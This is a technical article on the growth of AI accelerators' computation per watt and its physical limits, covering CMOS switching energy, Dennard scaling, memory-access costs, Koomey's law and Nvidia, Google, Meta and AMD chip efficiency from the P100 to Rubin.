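# Growth in AI computation per watt and its physical limits

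## What computation per watt means and where a chip's energy goes

Computation per watt is the amount of arithmetic a computer does each second for every watt of electricity it draws. Engineers also call it energy efficiency or performance per watt. It has risen more than a trillionfold since the first electronic computers. According to Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala (2026), in *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence*, one operation on the ENIAC of the 1940s took about 100 joules, while one on a modern accelerator takes on the order of picojoules (trillionths of a joule). An accelerator is a chip for the matrix arithmetic used in artificial intelligence, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) or Google's tensor processing units (TPUs).

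Computation per watt matters for AI because companies train and run their models in data centres with limited power. The limit may come from the grid connection, a permit, or the size of the on-site generators. Within that limit, the efficiency of the chips determines how much computing the site can do. Efficiency also has physical limits. Conventional transistors turn energy into heat every time they switch, and thermodynamics sets a minimum amount of heat for erasing a bit, known as Landauer's bound. Today's chips dissipate far more heat than this minimum.

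### The compute identity

Three quantities fix the rate at which a site computes:

compute rate = power × peak FLOP per joule × utilisation

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a multiplication or an addition. The step that AI chips repeat most often, multiplying two numbers and adding the product to a running total, counts by convention as two operations (Lemieux and Overton, 2026, *The Rise of Low Precision Floating Point*). FLOP/s is the number of operations per second. A joule is a unit of energy and a watt is one joule per second, so FLOP per joule and FLOP/s per watt are the same quantity. Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak rate that a real workload achieves. It stays below one because parts of the chip spend time waiting for data or for other chips.

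Take Nvidia's H100. It has a peak of 989.4 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, the figure that Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) use in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, and a rated power of 700 W. Dividing one by the other gives 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP per joule, which agrees with the value in Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). Suppose a small site supplies its H100s with one megawatt and they run at 40 per cent of peak:

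10⁶ W × 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP/J × 0.4 = 5.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

If the owner then replaces the chips with ones that do twice as much computation per joule, compute doubles to 1.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s on the same megawatt, and the electricity bill stays the same. Better utilisation would also increase compute, but from 40 per cent it can do so by at most a factor of 2.5. A power cap therefore fixes a site's compute only if chip efficiency and utilisation both stay constant.

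Each term can also mislead people who compare chips. A chip's rated power, or thermal design power, is the maximum sustained power its designers allow for, and the chip can draw less. Google's TPU v4 has a peak of 275 trillion FLOP/s and typically draws about 200 W (Jouppi and Swing, 2023, *A Machine Learning Supercomputer With An Optically Reconfigurable Interconnect and Embeddings Support*). Google set the rated power higher so that the chip would never have to slow down. Dividing the TPU v4's peak rate by its typical power gives 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP per joule. This matches the H100's figure only because the H100's peak rate is divided by its rated power.

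Facility power is everything the data centre draws, including servers, networking, cooling and conversion losses. In *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems*, Mamaluy, Udoy and colleagues (2026) estimate that cooling, power delivery and idle units multiply power use by 1.1 to 1.5. A facility drawing one megawatt therefore has between 670 and 910 kilowatts for computing equipment, and the accelerators use only part of that.

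Precision is the number of bits that store each number: 16 in the format FP16, 8 in FP8 and 4 in FP4. Careless comparisons of chip ratings can be wrong by a large factor. Katti and colleagues list the H100 at 3,958 trillion operations per second and 5.65 trillion per watt, four times the figures above for the same chip at the same 700 W. Their figures are for 8-bit operations, which the H100 does twice as fast as 16-bit ones, and include operations on zeros that the hardware skips, which doubles the rating again. A dense rating excludes these skipped operations.

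### Switching energy and leakage

Nearly all digital chips use a transistor technology called CMOS (complementary metal-oxide-semiconductor). A CMOS circuit represents a 1 or a 0 as a high or low voltage on a small piece of wire and the transistor gates attached to it. To change the value, the circuit charges or drains the wire and gates. Their capacitance, C, is the amount of charge this takes per volt. One full cycle of charging and discharging at a supply voltage V draws C × V² of energy from the supply. In conventional logic, all of this energy becomes heat, half while the charge flows in and half when the circuit drains it to ground.

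For a single transistor the amount is tiny. Mamaluy and colleagues, most of them at Sandia National Laboratories, simulated a current design and calculated a gate capacitance of about 64 attofarads (64 × 10⁻¹⁸ farads). At a supply of 0.7 V:

64 × 10⁻¹⁸ F × (0.7 V)² ≈ 31 × 10⁻¹⁸ J, or 31 attojoules

They give 30 to 50 attojoules, with the upper end allowing for stray capacitance around the gate. The H100 has 80 billion transistors and a clock that ticks 1.83 billion times a second. If each transistor used 31 attojoules on every tick, the gates alone would draw about 4,600 W, more than six times the chip's rated power. Most transistors must therefore stay idle during any given tick, and Ho and colleagues take about 10 per cent as a typical share that switches.

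At 700 W and 989.4 trillion FLOP/s, the H100 uses 0.71 picojoules per operation, about as much as 20,000 of the transistor switches just described. Some of the switching does the multiplication, but much of it happens in the circuits that fetch instructions, hold intermediate values and keep the chip's parts synchronized. Most of the remaining energy goes into wires.

Transistors also lose energy when they are off. An off transistor blocks current with an energy barrier, but electrons have a spread of thermal energies, and a few always have enough to cross it. The size of this leakage depends on the threshold voltage, the gate voltage at which the transistor turns on. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) gives a rule of thumb that leakage current rises about tenfold for every 100 millivolts by which designers lower the threshold. Old chips had thresholds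 of around 800 millivolts, so their designers could ignore leakage. By the same rule, lowering the threshold to 400 millivolts increases leakage about ten thousand times.

Estimates of how much modern chips leak vary widely. Ho and colleagues take a reported leakage of about 10 nanoamperes per transistor at 0.65 V, or 6.5 billionths of a watt, and multiply it by the H100's 80 billion transistors to get 520 W. That would leave only 180 W of the chip's rated power for computing, so its typical transistor must leak much less. They also cite a 2014 study that found leakage responsible for under 2 per cent of a processor's energy. The National Research Council calculated that the lowest-power design for a given speed has leakage at roughly 30 per cent of switching power. Forecasters in the early 2000s expected leakage to overtake switching power within the decade. It did not, because designers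 stopped lowering the threshold voltage, which also ended the industry's easiest source of efficiency gains.

### Dennard scaling and the stalled supply voltage

In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues showed that shrinking a transistor and lowering its voltage in the same proportion leaves a chip's power per square millimetre unchanged. If the transistor's dimensions and voltage both fall by a factor κ, which was typically 1.4 per chip generation, its capacitance also falls by κ. The switching energy, C × V², therefore falls by κ³, or about 2.7. The transistor also switches κ times faster, and κ² times as many (about twice as many) fit in the same area, so the increases in speed and density offset the drop in energy per switch.

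All of this depends on reducing the voltage. The table shows one generation of scaling with κ = 1.4, calculated from the scaling rules with and without that reduction.

| Change over one generation | Voltage falls with size | Voltage stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per unit area | × 2 | × 2 |
| Capacitance per transistor | ÷ 1.4 | ÷ 1.4 |
| Energy per switch | ÷ 2.7 | ÷ 1.4 |
| Power density, same clock rate | ÷ 1.4 | × 1.4 |
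| Power density, clock 1.4 times faster | unchanged | × 2 |

Over five generations, the left-hand column cuts switching energy by a factor of about 150 and the right-hand one by about 5.

Actual processors never followed the rule exactly. In the late 1980s, supply voltages stayed at 5 V for compatibility, and through the 1990s designers raised clock rates faster than the shrinking transistors justified. The National Research Council reports that, after removing the effect of manufacturing technology, Intel's Pentium 4 was about 6 times as fast as its i486 but used 23 times the power and about 4 times as much energy per instruction. Chip power was rising toward roughly 130 W, the most that air cooling could then handle.

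Supply voltage then stopped falling. A transistor's speed depends on the gap between its supply voltage and its threshold voltage. To lower the supply voltage without losing speed, designers have to lower the threshold too, and each 100-millivolt reduction in the threshold increases leakage tenfold. By the 130- and 90-nanometre manufacturing generations, leakage had become significant. Jouppi (2025), in *Architectures for the AI Era*, dates the end of Dennard scaling to around 2004. Clock rates levelled off at 3 to 4 gigahertz at about the same time, and manufacturers began putting several slower processor cores on a chip instead of one fast one.

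Supply voltage is now about 0.7 V, and Mamaluy and colleagues write of the "effective cessation" of voltage scaling. They add that switching energy, which scales as C × V², still falls with each generation because gate capacitance (C) does. Energy therefore falls only in proportion to capacitance, without the squared reduction that lower voltage (V) used to provide.

It is perfectly possible to run a chip at a lower voltage. Shekhar Borkar of Intel presented figures for a 32-nanometre test processor that the company built to work across a wide range:

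| Supply voltage | Clock rate | Power | Million instructions per second, per watt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 V | 915 MHz | 737 mW | 1,240 |
| 0.45 V | 60 MHz | 10 mW | 5,830 |
| 0.28 V | 3 MHz | 2 mW | 1,500 |

At 0.45 V the processor did 4.7 times as much work per joule as at 1.2 V, but ran fifteen times slower. C × V² alone would predict a sevenfold gain. Leakage probably accounts for most of the shortfall, because transistors leak for longer during each instruction when the clock is slow. Below that voltage the advantage mostly disappears. AI arithmetic divides well among many slow units, so an operator short of electricity could in principle gain efficiency this way, but would need about fifteen times as much silicon for the same output.

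### Moving data can cost more than arithmetic

A chip uses energy to bring numbers to its multipliers as well as to multiply them, and the two amounts differ in scale. The table below combines figures from three of the works above, in femtojoules (thousandths of a picojoule). The memory figures from Lemieux and Overton are for 64-bit accesses in 7-nanometre technology, divided here by 64 to give the energy per bit. HBM is high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked next to the processor in AI accelerators, and DDR is the ordinary memory of servers and PCs.

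| Event | Energy (fJ) | Energy for 16 bits (fJ) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching one transistor gate | 0.03–0.05 | – | Mamaluy and colleagues |
| Switching one logic gate | 0.1–100 | – | Ho and colleagues |
| 16-bit addition | – | 110 | Lemieux and Overton |
| 16-bit multiplication | – | 210 | Lemieux and Overton |
| Reading a bit from small on-chip memory | 120 | 1,900 | Lemieux and Overton |
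| Sending a bit across the chip | 600 | 9,600 | Ho and colleagues |
| Sending a bit off the chip | 1,000–10,000 | 16,000–160,000 | Ho and colleagues |
| Reading a bit from HBM2 | 5,500 | 87,500 | Lemieux and Overton |
| Reading a bit from DDR3/4 | 20,000 | 325,000 | Lemieux and Overton |

The rows come from different chips and years, and Ho and colleagues offer theirs only as illustrations, but this hardly affects the central comparison between arithmetic and memory. A 16-bit multiplication and addition together use 320 femtojoules, and reading one 16-bit number from HBM2 uses about 270 times as much. A chip that fetched every number from HBM2 each time it was used would use over 99 per cent of its energy on memory.

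Accelerators avoid this by using each number they fetch many times. Google's first TPU sent numbers through a grid of 256 by 256 multipliers, each of which passed its inputs to its neighbour. According to Jouppi, this reused each fetched value more than 100 times and cut the energy overhead per operation more than tenfold. Large matrix multiplications suit such a grid, but generating text for a few users suits it much less, because the chip does only a little arithmetic with each weight it reads from memory. This may explain why Mamaluy and colleagues put the system-level energy of GPUs and TPUs at 10 to 100 picojoules per operation, whereas the H100's rating implies 0.71. The H100 would reach that range only at a utilisation of about a tenth or less, which is plausible for work limited by memory access but far too low for well-organised training.

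Moving data over longer distances takes more energy, again because of capacitance. On-chip wires have about 2 picofarads per centimetre, and Ho and colleagues point out that this barely changes as manufacturers shrink the wires. One centimetre of wire thus has about as much capacitance as 31,000 of the transistor gates described above. Charging it to 0.7 V stores about 500 femtojoules, close to the 600 in the table. As transistors got smaller, wires took a growing share of the energy, and by 2004 one study attributed about half of switching power to them.

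Energy efficiency has improved unevenly since then. *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (2026) reports that between the 45- and 7-nanometre generations, the energy of a 32-bit floating-point operation fell from 3.7 to 1.31 picojoules, while that of a 64-bit read from DDR memory stayed at about 1,300 picojoules. HBM cut the energy of a read to between 250 and 450 picojoules. A summary of Google's figures by Cadence, a maker of chip-design software, also shows uneven gains over the period, averaging 2.6 times but reaching only 1.3 to 2.4 times for on-chip memory. Main memory improved the most, by 6.3 times, because new packaging placed it closer to the processor.

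Arithmetic still accounts for a significant share of the energy an accelerator uses at full load. The 7-nanometre figures give an average of 160 femtojoules per 16-bit operation, a little over a fifth of the H100's 710, though the true share is probably lower because the H100 uses a newer manufacturing process. *Mixed-Precision Computing for Scientific Discovery* (2026) attributes only a "tiny fraction" of total energy to the floating-point unit, which is fair for general-purpose processors but too strong for a busy accelerator. If a fifth is about right, a chip that used no energy for data movement or overhead would be around five times as efficient as an H100, and any further gain would have to come from arithmetic that uses less energy. Lower precision saves energy on data movement because fewer bits have to travel, and on arithmetic because the number of logic gates in a multiplier grows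 with the square of the number of significant digits it handles.

### Koomey's law

The long-term trend in these gains is named after Jonathan Koomey, who researches the energy use of information technology. In 2011 he and three co-authors published estimates of computations per kilowatt-hour for machines going back to 1946, and found that efficiency had doubled about every 1.5 years. According to the abstract that Koomey reproduced in *Technology Review reported today on our computing efficiency trends analysis*, efficiency grew faster in the era of vacuum tubes and during the change from tubes to transistors, and more slowly while computers used discrete transistors.

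In *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time*, Koomey found that efficiency doubled every 2.6 years after 2000, and he attributed the slowdown to the end of Dennard scaling. Other versions of the analysis give 2.7 years, the figure that Ho and colleagues quote. At that rate, efficiency grows about 13-fold in a decade, compared with about 100-fold when it doubles every 1.5 years.

Later data show efficiency improving at the slower pace or slightly faster. In *Evolution of computing energy efficiency*, Prieto, Prieto and Escobar (2024) found that the efficiency of high-performance computers doubled every 2.29 years from 2008 to 2023. Epoch AI estimates a slightly shorter doubling time of about two years for leading AI chips. These rates are empirical trends rather than physical laws. The machines improved for several reasons at once, but falling voltage contributed little after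 about 2004.

Koomey's measure is efficiency at peak output. In a 2016 article for Electronic Design, he and Sam Naffziger of the chipmaker AMD argued that this had become the wrong measure for most devices, since a typical computer runs at its peak only 1 or 2 per cent of the time. Efficiency in typical use had kept doubling about every 1.7 years in AMD's notebook products, largely because engineers had learned to switch off idle parts. A cluster that trains a model around the clock has few idle parts to switch off, so the slower, peak-output trend applies to it.

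## How fast AI chips have gained efficiency, from P100 to Rubin

Published estimates of the growth in AI chips' computation per watt range from 26 to 40 per cent a year. Over ten years the lower rate multiplies efficiency by 10 and the higher one by 29, so a long forecast depends heavily on which rate it uses. These estimates can be checked against Nvidia's main data-centre chips, from the P100 of 2016 to the Rubin of 2026. Their efficiency in 16-bit arithmetic rose about thirtyfold up to 2024 and has been flat since. The later gains are in 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic and benefit only software that can use those formats.

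### Three published estimates

| What the estimate follows | Arithmetic | Power counted | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 43 machine-learning chips, 2010–2023 | 32-bit | Rated power of the chip | 26% | 3.0 years |
| Top-ten AI supercomputers, 2019–2025 | 16-bit | Whole facility | 34% | 2.4 years |
| Leading GPUs and TPUs, to 2024 | 16-bit | Chip | 40% | 2 years |

The lowest estimate of efficiency growth comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. It collected specifications for 47 accelerators common in machine-learning experiments between 2010 and 2023. For 43 of them, it divided peak 32-bit FLOP/s by rated power. The fitted trend doubles every 3.0 years, with a 90 per cent interval of 2.7 to 3.3 years. For general GPUs, the doubling time was 2.7 years.

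Epoch AI published the highest figure, 40 per cent a year, in October 2024. It is based on the 16-bit ratings of only the leading GPUs and TPUs. The accompanying database covers more than 170 accelerators.

The middle estimate comes from Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, with a 90 per cent interval of 25 to 43 per cent a year. They divided the peak performance of each of 57 systems by the power of its whole facility. Each system ranked among the world's ten fastest at 16-bit arithmetic when it first ran.

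The number format probably explains much of the gap between 26 and 40 per cent. A GPU does ordinary 32-bit arithmetic in general processing units, but most 16-bit AI arithmetic runs in matrix units, which Nvidia calls tensor cores. These only multiply blocks of numbers and add up the results. A 32-bit trend therefore misses the part of the chip that matters most for AI. The ranking of two chips can even reverse between formats. Nvidia's L40 was the most efficient chip in the 32-bit study, at 0.30 × 10¹² FLOP per joule, about three times the H100's figure. At 16 bits, the L40 reaches 0.6 × 10¹² FLOP per joule and the H100 reaches 1.4 × 10¹².

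The trend also depends on which chips are included. A trend through all 43 chips includes many that were never the most efficient of their year. Pilz and colleagues found the same effect with speed. Performance per chip grew by 60 per cent a year in the leading supercomputers, compared with 38 per cent for AI chips in general at 16 bits. They think this is probably because leading systems mostly use leading chips.

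Speed per chip is a poor guide to efficiency, however. If performance per chip grows by 60 per cent a year and efficiency by 34 per cent, power per chip must grow by about a fifth a year. A site with a fixed power supply can then run fewer chips with each generation.

Pilz and colleagues attribute almost all of the improvement in whole-facility efficiency to new chips, because cooling and power conversion were already efficient and improved by less than 5 per cent a year. This result follows partly from their method. When an owner had not reported a system's power, they estimated it from the chips, assuming that chips take a fixed share of the computing equipment's power. Those estimates would not reflect any independent savings in processors, switches or storage.

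The largest systems at each end of their period give a slower rate than the fitted trend. Summit, the leader in January 2019, had 27,648 V100 chips and needed 13 MW. Colossus, the leader in March 2025, had 200,000 H100s and H200s and needed an estimated 300 MW. Multiplying the chips by their 16-bit ratings gives 0.27 × 10¹² FLOP per joule for Summit and 0.66 × 10¹² for Colossus. That is a factor of 2.5 in about six years, or 16 per cent a year. Two machines are weak evidence against a trend fitted to 57, particularly when the power of one is an estimate, but the comparison shows how much the choice of systems matters. (The paper prints Summit's performance as 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. The chip count gives 3.5 × 10¹⁸, which also fits the paper's statement that Colossus was over 50 times as fast.)

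There appears to be no newer estimate. Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, a topic page with entries up to September 2026, still gives roughly 40 per cent a year. The 2024 analysis behind that figure was too early to include Nvidia's Blackwell generation, and noted only that it might be more efficient, depending on its power consumption.

### Seven Nvidia chips compared

The table gives dense ratings in 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and efficiency in 10¹² FLOP per joule. The GB200 is a version of the B200 that Nvidia pairs with its own processor and runs at higher power.

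| Chip | Year | Rated power (W) | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit | Efficiency at 16 bits | Efficiency at lowest precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | 2016 | 300 | 0.021 | – | – | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| V100 | 2017 | 300 | 0.125 | – | – | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| A100 | 2020 | 400 | 0.312 | – | – | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| H100 | 2022 | 700 | 0.989 | 1.98 | – | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| B200 | 2024 | 1,000 | 2.25 | 4.5 | 9 | 2.25 | 9 |
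| GB200 | 2024 | 1,200 | 2.5 | 5 | 10 | 2.1 | 8.3 |
| B300 | 2025 | 1,400 | 2.5 | 5 | 15 | 1.8 | 10.7 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 1,800–2,300 | 4 | 17.5 | 35 | 1.7–2.2 | 15–19 |

Only floating-point formats count here, so the A100's 8-bit column is empty even though the chip also does 8-bit integer arithmetic. The 16-bit ratings up to the B300 match Epoch AI's list of chip specifications after rounding. Rubin's ratings come from Nvidia's product page.

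The power ratings are less certain. For the P100, V100 and A100, the table uses the commonly quoted figures for Nvidia's server modules. For Blackwell, *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026), an analysis for the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, gives a range of 1,000 to 1,400 W. The table uses the low end for the B200 and the high end for the B300.

The GB200's 1,200 W figure has some indirect support. gu-log's *NVIDIA's Compute Magic* (2026), a blog post relaying SemiAnalysis's figures, reports that dense 8-bit computation per watt rose 47 per cent from Hopper (the H100's generation) to Blackwell, and 83 per cent from Blackwell to Rubin. Power ratings of 700 W for Hopper, 1,200 W for Blackwell and 2,300 W for Rubin reproduce both percentages.

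### Efficiency at 16 bits has stopped rising

In the 16-bit column, efficiency rose almost sixfold from the P100 to the V100 in little more than a year. It then rose 5.4-fold from the V100 to the B200 over nearly seven years, or 28 per cent a year. Measured from the P100 instead, the growth rate up to the B200 is about 54 per cent a year, nearly twice as high, because it includes the unusually large first step. The published rate of 40 per cent falls between the two.

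After the B200, 16-bit efficiency does not rise. The GB200 and B300 are slightly less efficient because Nvidia raised their power by more than their 16-bit speed. Rubin matches the B200 only if it can run at its full rated speed on 1,800 W. At 2,300 W, it does about a fifth less 16-bit work per joule than the B200.

Efficiency changed very differently in other number formats. The next table compares the H100 with Rubin, using ratings that Nvidia published for 64-bit and 32-bit arithmetic alongside those above. The last column gives the change per watt, first with Rubin at 2,300 W and then at 1,800 W.

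| Arithmetic | H100 (10¹² FLOP/s) | Rubin (10¹² FLOP/s) | Change per watt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit, general units | 34 | 33 | × 0.30–0.38 |
| 32-bit, general units | 67 | 130 | × 0.59–0.75 |
| 16-bit, matrix units | 989 | 4,000 | × 1.2–1.6 |
| 8-bit, matrix units | 1,979 | 17,500 | × 2.7–3.4 |
| Lowest precision offered | 1,979 (8-bit) | 35,000 (4-bit) | × 5.4–6.9 |

Between the H100 and Rubin, about four years apart, the growth in computation per watt depended on numerical precision. It was 5 to 12 per cent a year at 16 bits, 28 to 36 per cent at 8 bits, and 52 to 62 per cent for users who moved from 8 bits on the H100 to 4 bits on Rubin. In double precision, which many scientific simulations need, computation per watt fell by more than half, though Nvidia partly makes up for this with software that assembles 64-bit results from several lower-precision operations. A forecast of 40 per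 cent annual growth for all computing would have been too high for 16-bit work and too low for work that moved to 4 bits.

Dividing speed by rated power may make Rubin look less efficient at 16 bits than it is. A chip has one rated power for all its formats, and designers have to set it for the most demanding work. If 16-bit arithmetic leaves part of Rubin's low-precision hardware idle, the chip may draw less than 2,300 W, though only measurements could show how much less. The ratings do show that Nvidia put little of Rubin's additional hardware into 16-bit speed. Chu and colleagues interpret this as a bet that most training and inference will move to 8 and 4 bits.

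### How far Rubin improves on Blackwell

At 4 bits Rubin is clearly more efficient than Blackwell, but the size of the gain depends on which power ratings one compares:

| Blackwell chip | Rubin at 2,300 W | Rubin at 1,800 W |
|---|---|---|
| GB200 rating, at 1,000 W | × 1.5 | × 1.9 |
| GB200 rating, at 1,200 W | × 1.8 | × 2.3 |
| B300 rating, at 1,400 W | × 1.4 | × 1.8 |

Rubin's gain is smallest over the B300, whose 4-bit rating is 50% higher than the GB200's. The first row combines the GB200's speed with the B200's power, which makes Blackwell look more efficient than either chip. The figure of 1.8, from the GB200 at 1,200 W and Rubin at 2,300 W, is the best supported of the six because it compares the versions used in Nvidia's racks, each at its maximum power.

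According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct*, Nvidia raised Rubin's power rating from 1.8 to 2.3 kW to stay ahead of AMD's MI455X, but the source was unofficial and Nvidia had not confirmed the report. Chu and colleagues instead describe the two numbers as standard, software-controlled power settings of one chip. Nvidia considers the lower setting best for performance per watt. Customers can also choose their own limit up to 2.3 kW, and several large cloud companies and AI laboratories already ran earlier GPUs below their maximum to save power.

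Chu and colleagues report that moving from the lower setting to the higher one increases a rack's power by 20 per cent and its performance by well under 20 per cent. If the chip's speed is 35 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at the higher setting, it must be at least 29 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at the lower one. That narrows the range for its efficiency at the lower setting to between 16 and 19 × 10¹² FLOP per joule, compared with 15 × 10¹² at full power. An operator with limited electricity would choose the lower setting and buy more chips.

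*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) argues that Rubin's FLOP per joule is not strictly higher than Blackwell's, because power per chip rose so much. This holds at 16 bits, but the paper's 4-bit comparison appears to contain an error. It gives the B200 about 40 × 10¹² operations per joule at roughly 1 kW, which would require a rating of 40 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Blackwell's dense rating is about 10 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and counting skipped zeros doubles that to 20 × 10¹⁵. With the corrected figure, Rubin performs more operations per joule than Blackwell on both dense and sparse ratings.

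Nvidia advertises 50 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for Rubin's 4-bit inference, which would make the chip five times as fast as Blackwell. An early report by SemiAnalysis took this for a dense rating, but Nvidia now labels it sparse and gives 35 × 10¹⁵ as the dense figure. To reach the higher figure, the chip has to find zeros in the data while it runs and skip them, so the gain depends on how many zeros there are. Chu and colleagues report that many engineers doubt this will work well. Programmers had largely ignored the sparsity feature of earlier chips because it forced half of the values in a block to zero and reduced accuracy.

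Nvidia has also begun to rate Rubin's performance for whole sites. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a report from a chip-design conference, describes a presentation that put the 4-bit training performance of a 100 MW site at 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. This is the dense rating of one GPU multiplied by the 40,000 GPUs that Nvidia lists for such a site, and it works out at 14 × 10¹² FLOP per joule. With that many GPUs, the site has only 2,500 W for each. At their maximum setting, the GPUs alone would draw 92 MW, leaving 8 MW for processors, networking and everything else. The specification therefore appears to combine the chips' peak speed with a power budget in which they seldom all draw their maximum at once. Nvidia says that smoothing out power peaks and related measures could fit up to 40 per cent more GPUs into the same supply.

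### Where the gains came from

Over ten years, from the P100 at 16 bits to Rubin at 4 bits and full power, peak FLOP per joule rose about 215-fold. The ratings allow a rough split:

215 ≈ 4 (first matrix units) × 8.75 (16 to 4 bits) × 6 (everything else)

The factor of 4 comes from the matrix units in the V100, the first Nvidia chip in the table to have them. Epoch AI lists the chip's 16-bit speed as about 120 trillion FLOP/s with them and 31 trillion without. Both figures are for the same chip with the same power rating, so newer transistors cannot explain the difference. The matrix units do the same arithmetic with far less fetching and storing per operation, and the earlier energy figures showed that most of the potential savings were there. The rest of the gain from P100 to V100 was small. At the same 300 W, the V100 was only about 1.5 times as fast in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic.

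Introducing matrix units was a one-time gain, but Nvidia kept enlarging them relative to the rest of the chip. On the H100, they are about 7.5 times as fast as the general units at 16 bits. The factor of 6 includes the effect of this enlargement.

The factor of 8.75 is the ratio of Rubin's 4-bit rating to its 16-bit rating. On Blackwell the ratio is 4, because each halving of the number of bits doubles the speed. Rubin's ratio is larger because, according to Chu and colleagues, Nvidia doubled the width of the matrix units for 4-bit and 8-bit numbers but left the 16-bit width unchanged. About half of the precision gain therefore comes from the narrower formats, and the rest from the additional circuits.

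Across the accelerators in the earlier Epoch AI study, 16-bit matrix arithmetic was on average about 8 times as fast as 32-bit arithmetic on the same chip, and 8-bit about 13 times as fast. Here too, smaller numbers accounted for only part of the speedup, since designers had also added matrix instructions and removed unnecessary data buffers. The direct saving from narrower numbers can still be large. The study cites an estimate that a 64-bit multiplier takes up about five times the area of a 32-bit one, with a similar ratio between 32 and 16 bits.

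What remains is a factor of about 6 at full power, or nearly 8 at the 1,800 W rating. That is 20 to 23 per cent a year from manufacturing, wider matrix units and better circuit design together. The ratings do not separate these causes, but transistor counts help for the last three generations:

| | H100 | GB200 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors (billions) | 80 | 208 | 336 |
| 16-bit FLOP/s per transistor | 12,400 | 12,000 | 11,900 |
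| Lowest-precision FLOP/s per transistor | 24,700 | 48,100 | 104,200 |
| Rated power per transistor (billionths of a watt) | 8.8 | 5.8 | 5.4–6.8 |

FLOP per joule is FLOP/s per transistor divided by power per transistor. 16-bit FLOP/s per transistor has hardly changed since the H100. The fourfold increase in 16-bit FLOP/s came entirely from using more transistors.

Larger packages made those numbers possible. Manufacturing equipment cannot print a single piece of silicon larger than 858 square millimetres, and AI chips had reached that limit by the early 2020s. Blackwell and Rubin each join two large pieces in one package. Rubin also moves its external connections onto separate small pieces, which SemiAnalysis says leaves more room for computing on the main ones. These changes make the chip faster, but every added transistor also uses power, so a larger package does little for efficiency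 by itself. Its short internal links do save some of the energy used to communicate between chips.

From the H100 to Blackwell, rated power per transistor fell by about a third, which accounts for the entire gain in 16-bit efficiency. Nvidia made both in versions of the same 4-nanometre process, so design changes probably contributed more than the manufacturing did. Rubin then moved to a 3-nanometre process, and power per transistor stayed roughly where it was. A higher clock rate is one likely reason. Chu and colleagues put the increase at 25 per cent and break down Rubin's 4-bit rating as follows:

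| Part of the increase from GB200 to Rubin | GB200 | Rubin | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processing blocks | 160 | 224 | 1.4 |
| 4-bit multiply-adds per block and tick | 16,384 | 32,768 | 2 |
| Clock rate (GHz) | 1.90 | 2.38 | 1.25 |
| Total | | | 3.5 |

Multiplying Rubin's three values, and counting each multiply-add as two operations, gives 35 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which matches its dense rating. At 16 bits, only the number of blocks and the clock rate increased. Together they would raise the rating by a factor of 1.75, but it rose by a factor of 1.6, possibly because the chip runs 16-bit work at a slightly lower clock rate.

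A faster clock usually needs a higher voltage, so power rises faster than speed. More blocks also draw more power. Of the three changes, the wider matrix units are the most likely reason efficiency improved, because each instruction then directs twice as much arithmetic. The new process probably saved energy too, but Nvidia seems to have used much of that saving to increase speed.

Faster memory also used some of the added power. Nvidia now rates Rubin's memory at 19.2 terabytes a second, while Sharma gives about 8 for the B200. At the 5.5 picojoules per bit given earlier for HBM2, the additional traffic would draw about 500 W at full rate. This is a rough upper limit, because Rubin's newer HBM4 memory should need less energy per bit, but even half of it would be a noticeable part of the increase. Faster memory doesn't raise a chip's peak rating, but it helps the chip get closer to that peak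 on work limited by memory, such as text generation.

### Google, Meta and AMD

Google's chips have gained speed at almost the same rate as Nvidia's, about 54 per cent a year per chip. In Epoch AI's list, the rated 16-bit speed of Google's chips rose from 45 trillion FLOP/s for the TPU v2 of 2017 to 920 trillion for the TPU v6e of 2024, a factor of about 20 in seven years. Nvidia's rose by a factor of 18 from the V100 to the B200, over slightly less time.

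It is harder to tell whether efficiency kept pace at Google, because few power ratings for its newer chips are public. The best-documented chip is the TPU v4 of 2021, which performs about 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP per joule at its typical power. Nvidia's A100, from the previous year, reaches 0.78 × 10¹² at its rated power. Using typical power for the TPU favours Google, but the two chips would be equally efficient only if the TPU's rated power were about 350 W, well above the 200 W it typically draws. Google was therefore probably ahead of Nvidia in that generation, though one pair of chips does not show whether its efficiency has grown faster.

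Epoch AI names Meta's MTIA as the most efficient accelerator at 16 bits in 2024, with up to 2.1 × 10¹² FLOP per joule. At that efficiency, the second version's rated speed of about 180 trillion FLOP/s implies a power of about 85 W. Nvidia's B200, presented within weeks of it, reaches 2.25 × 10¹² FLOP per joule at 1,000 W. The two chips have nearly the same 16-bit efficiency even though their power differs more than tenfold, which fits the view that packing more silicon into a chip mainly adds speed rather than efficiency.

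AMD's MI300X of 2023 was rated 3.4 times as fast at 16-bit computation as its MI250X of 2021, and the MI325X of 2024 had the same rating as the MI300X. Tom's Hardware cites a projection that the MI455X, AMD's competitor to Rubin, will probably need about 1.7 kW. Like Nvidia, AMD is evidently raising the power of each chip to gain speed, so speed per chip alone does not show how much computation a site with a fixed power supply can run.

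## Four-bit arithmetic in training and inference

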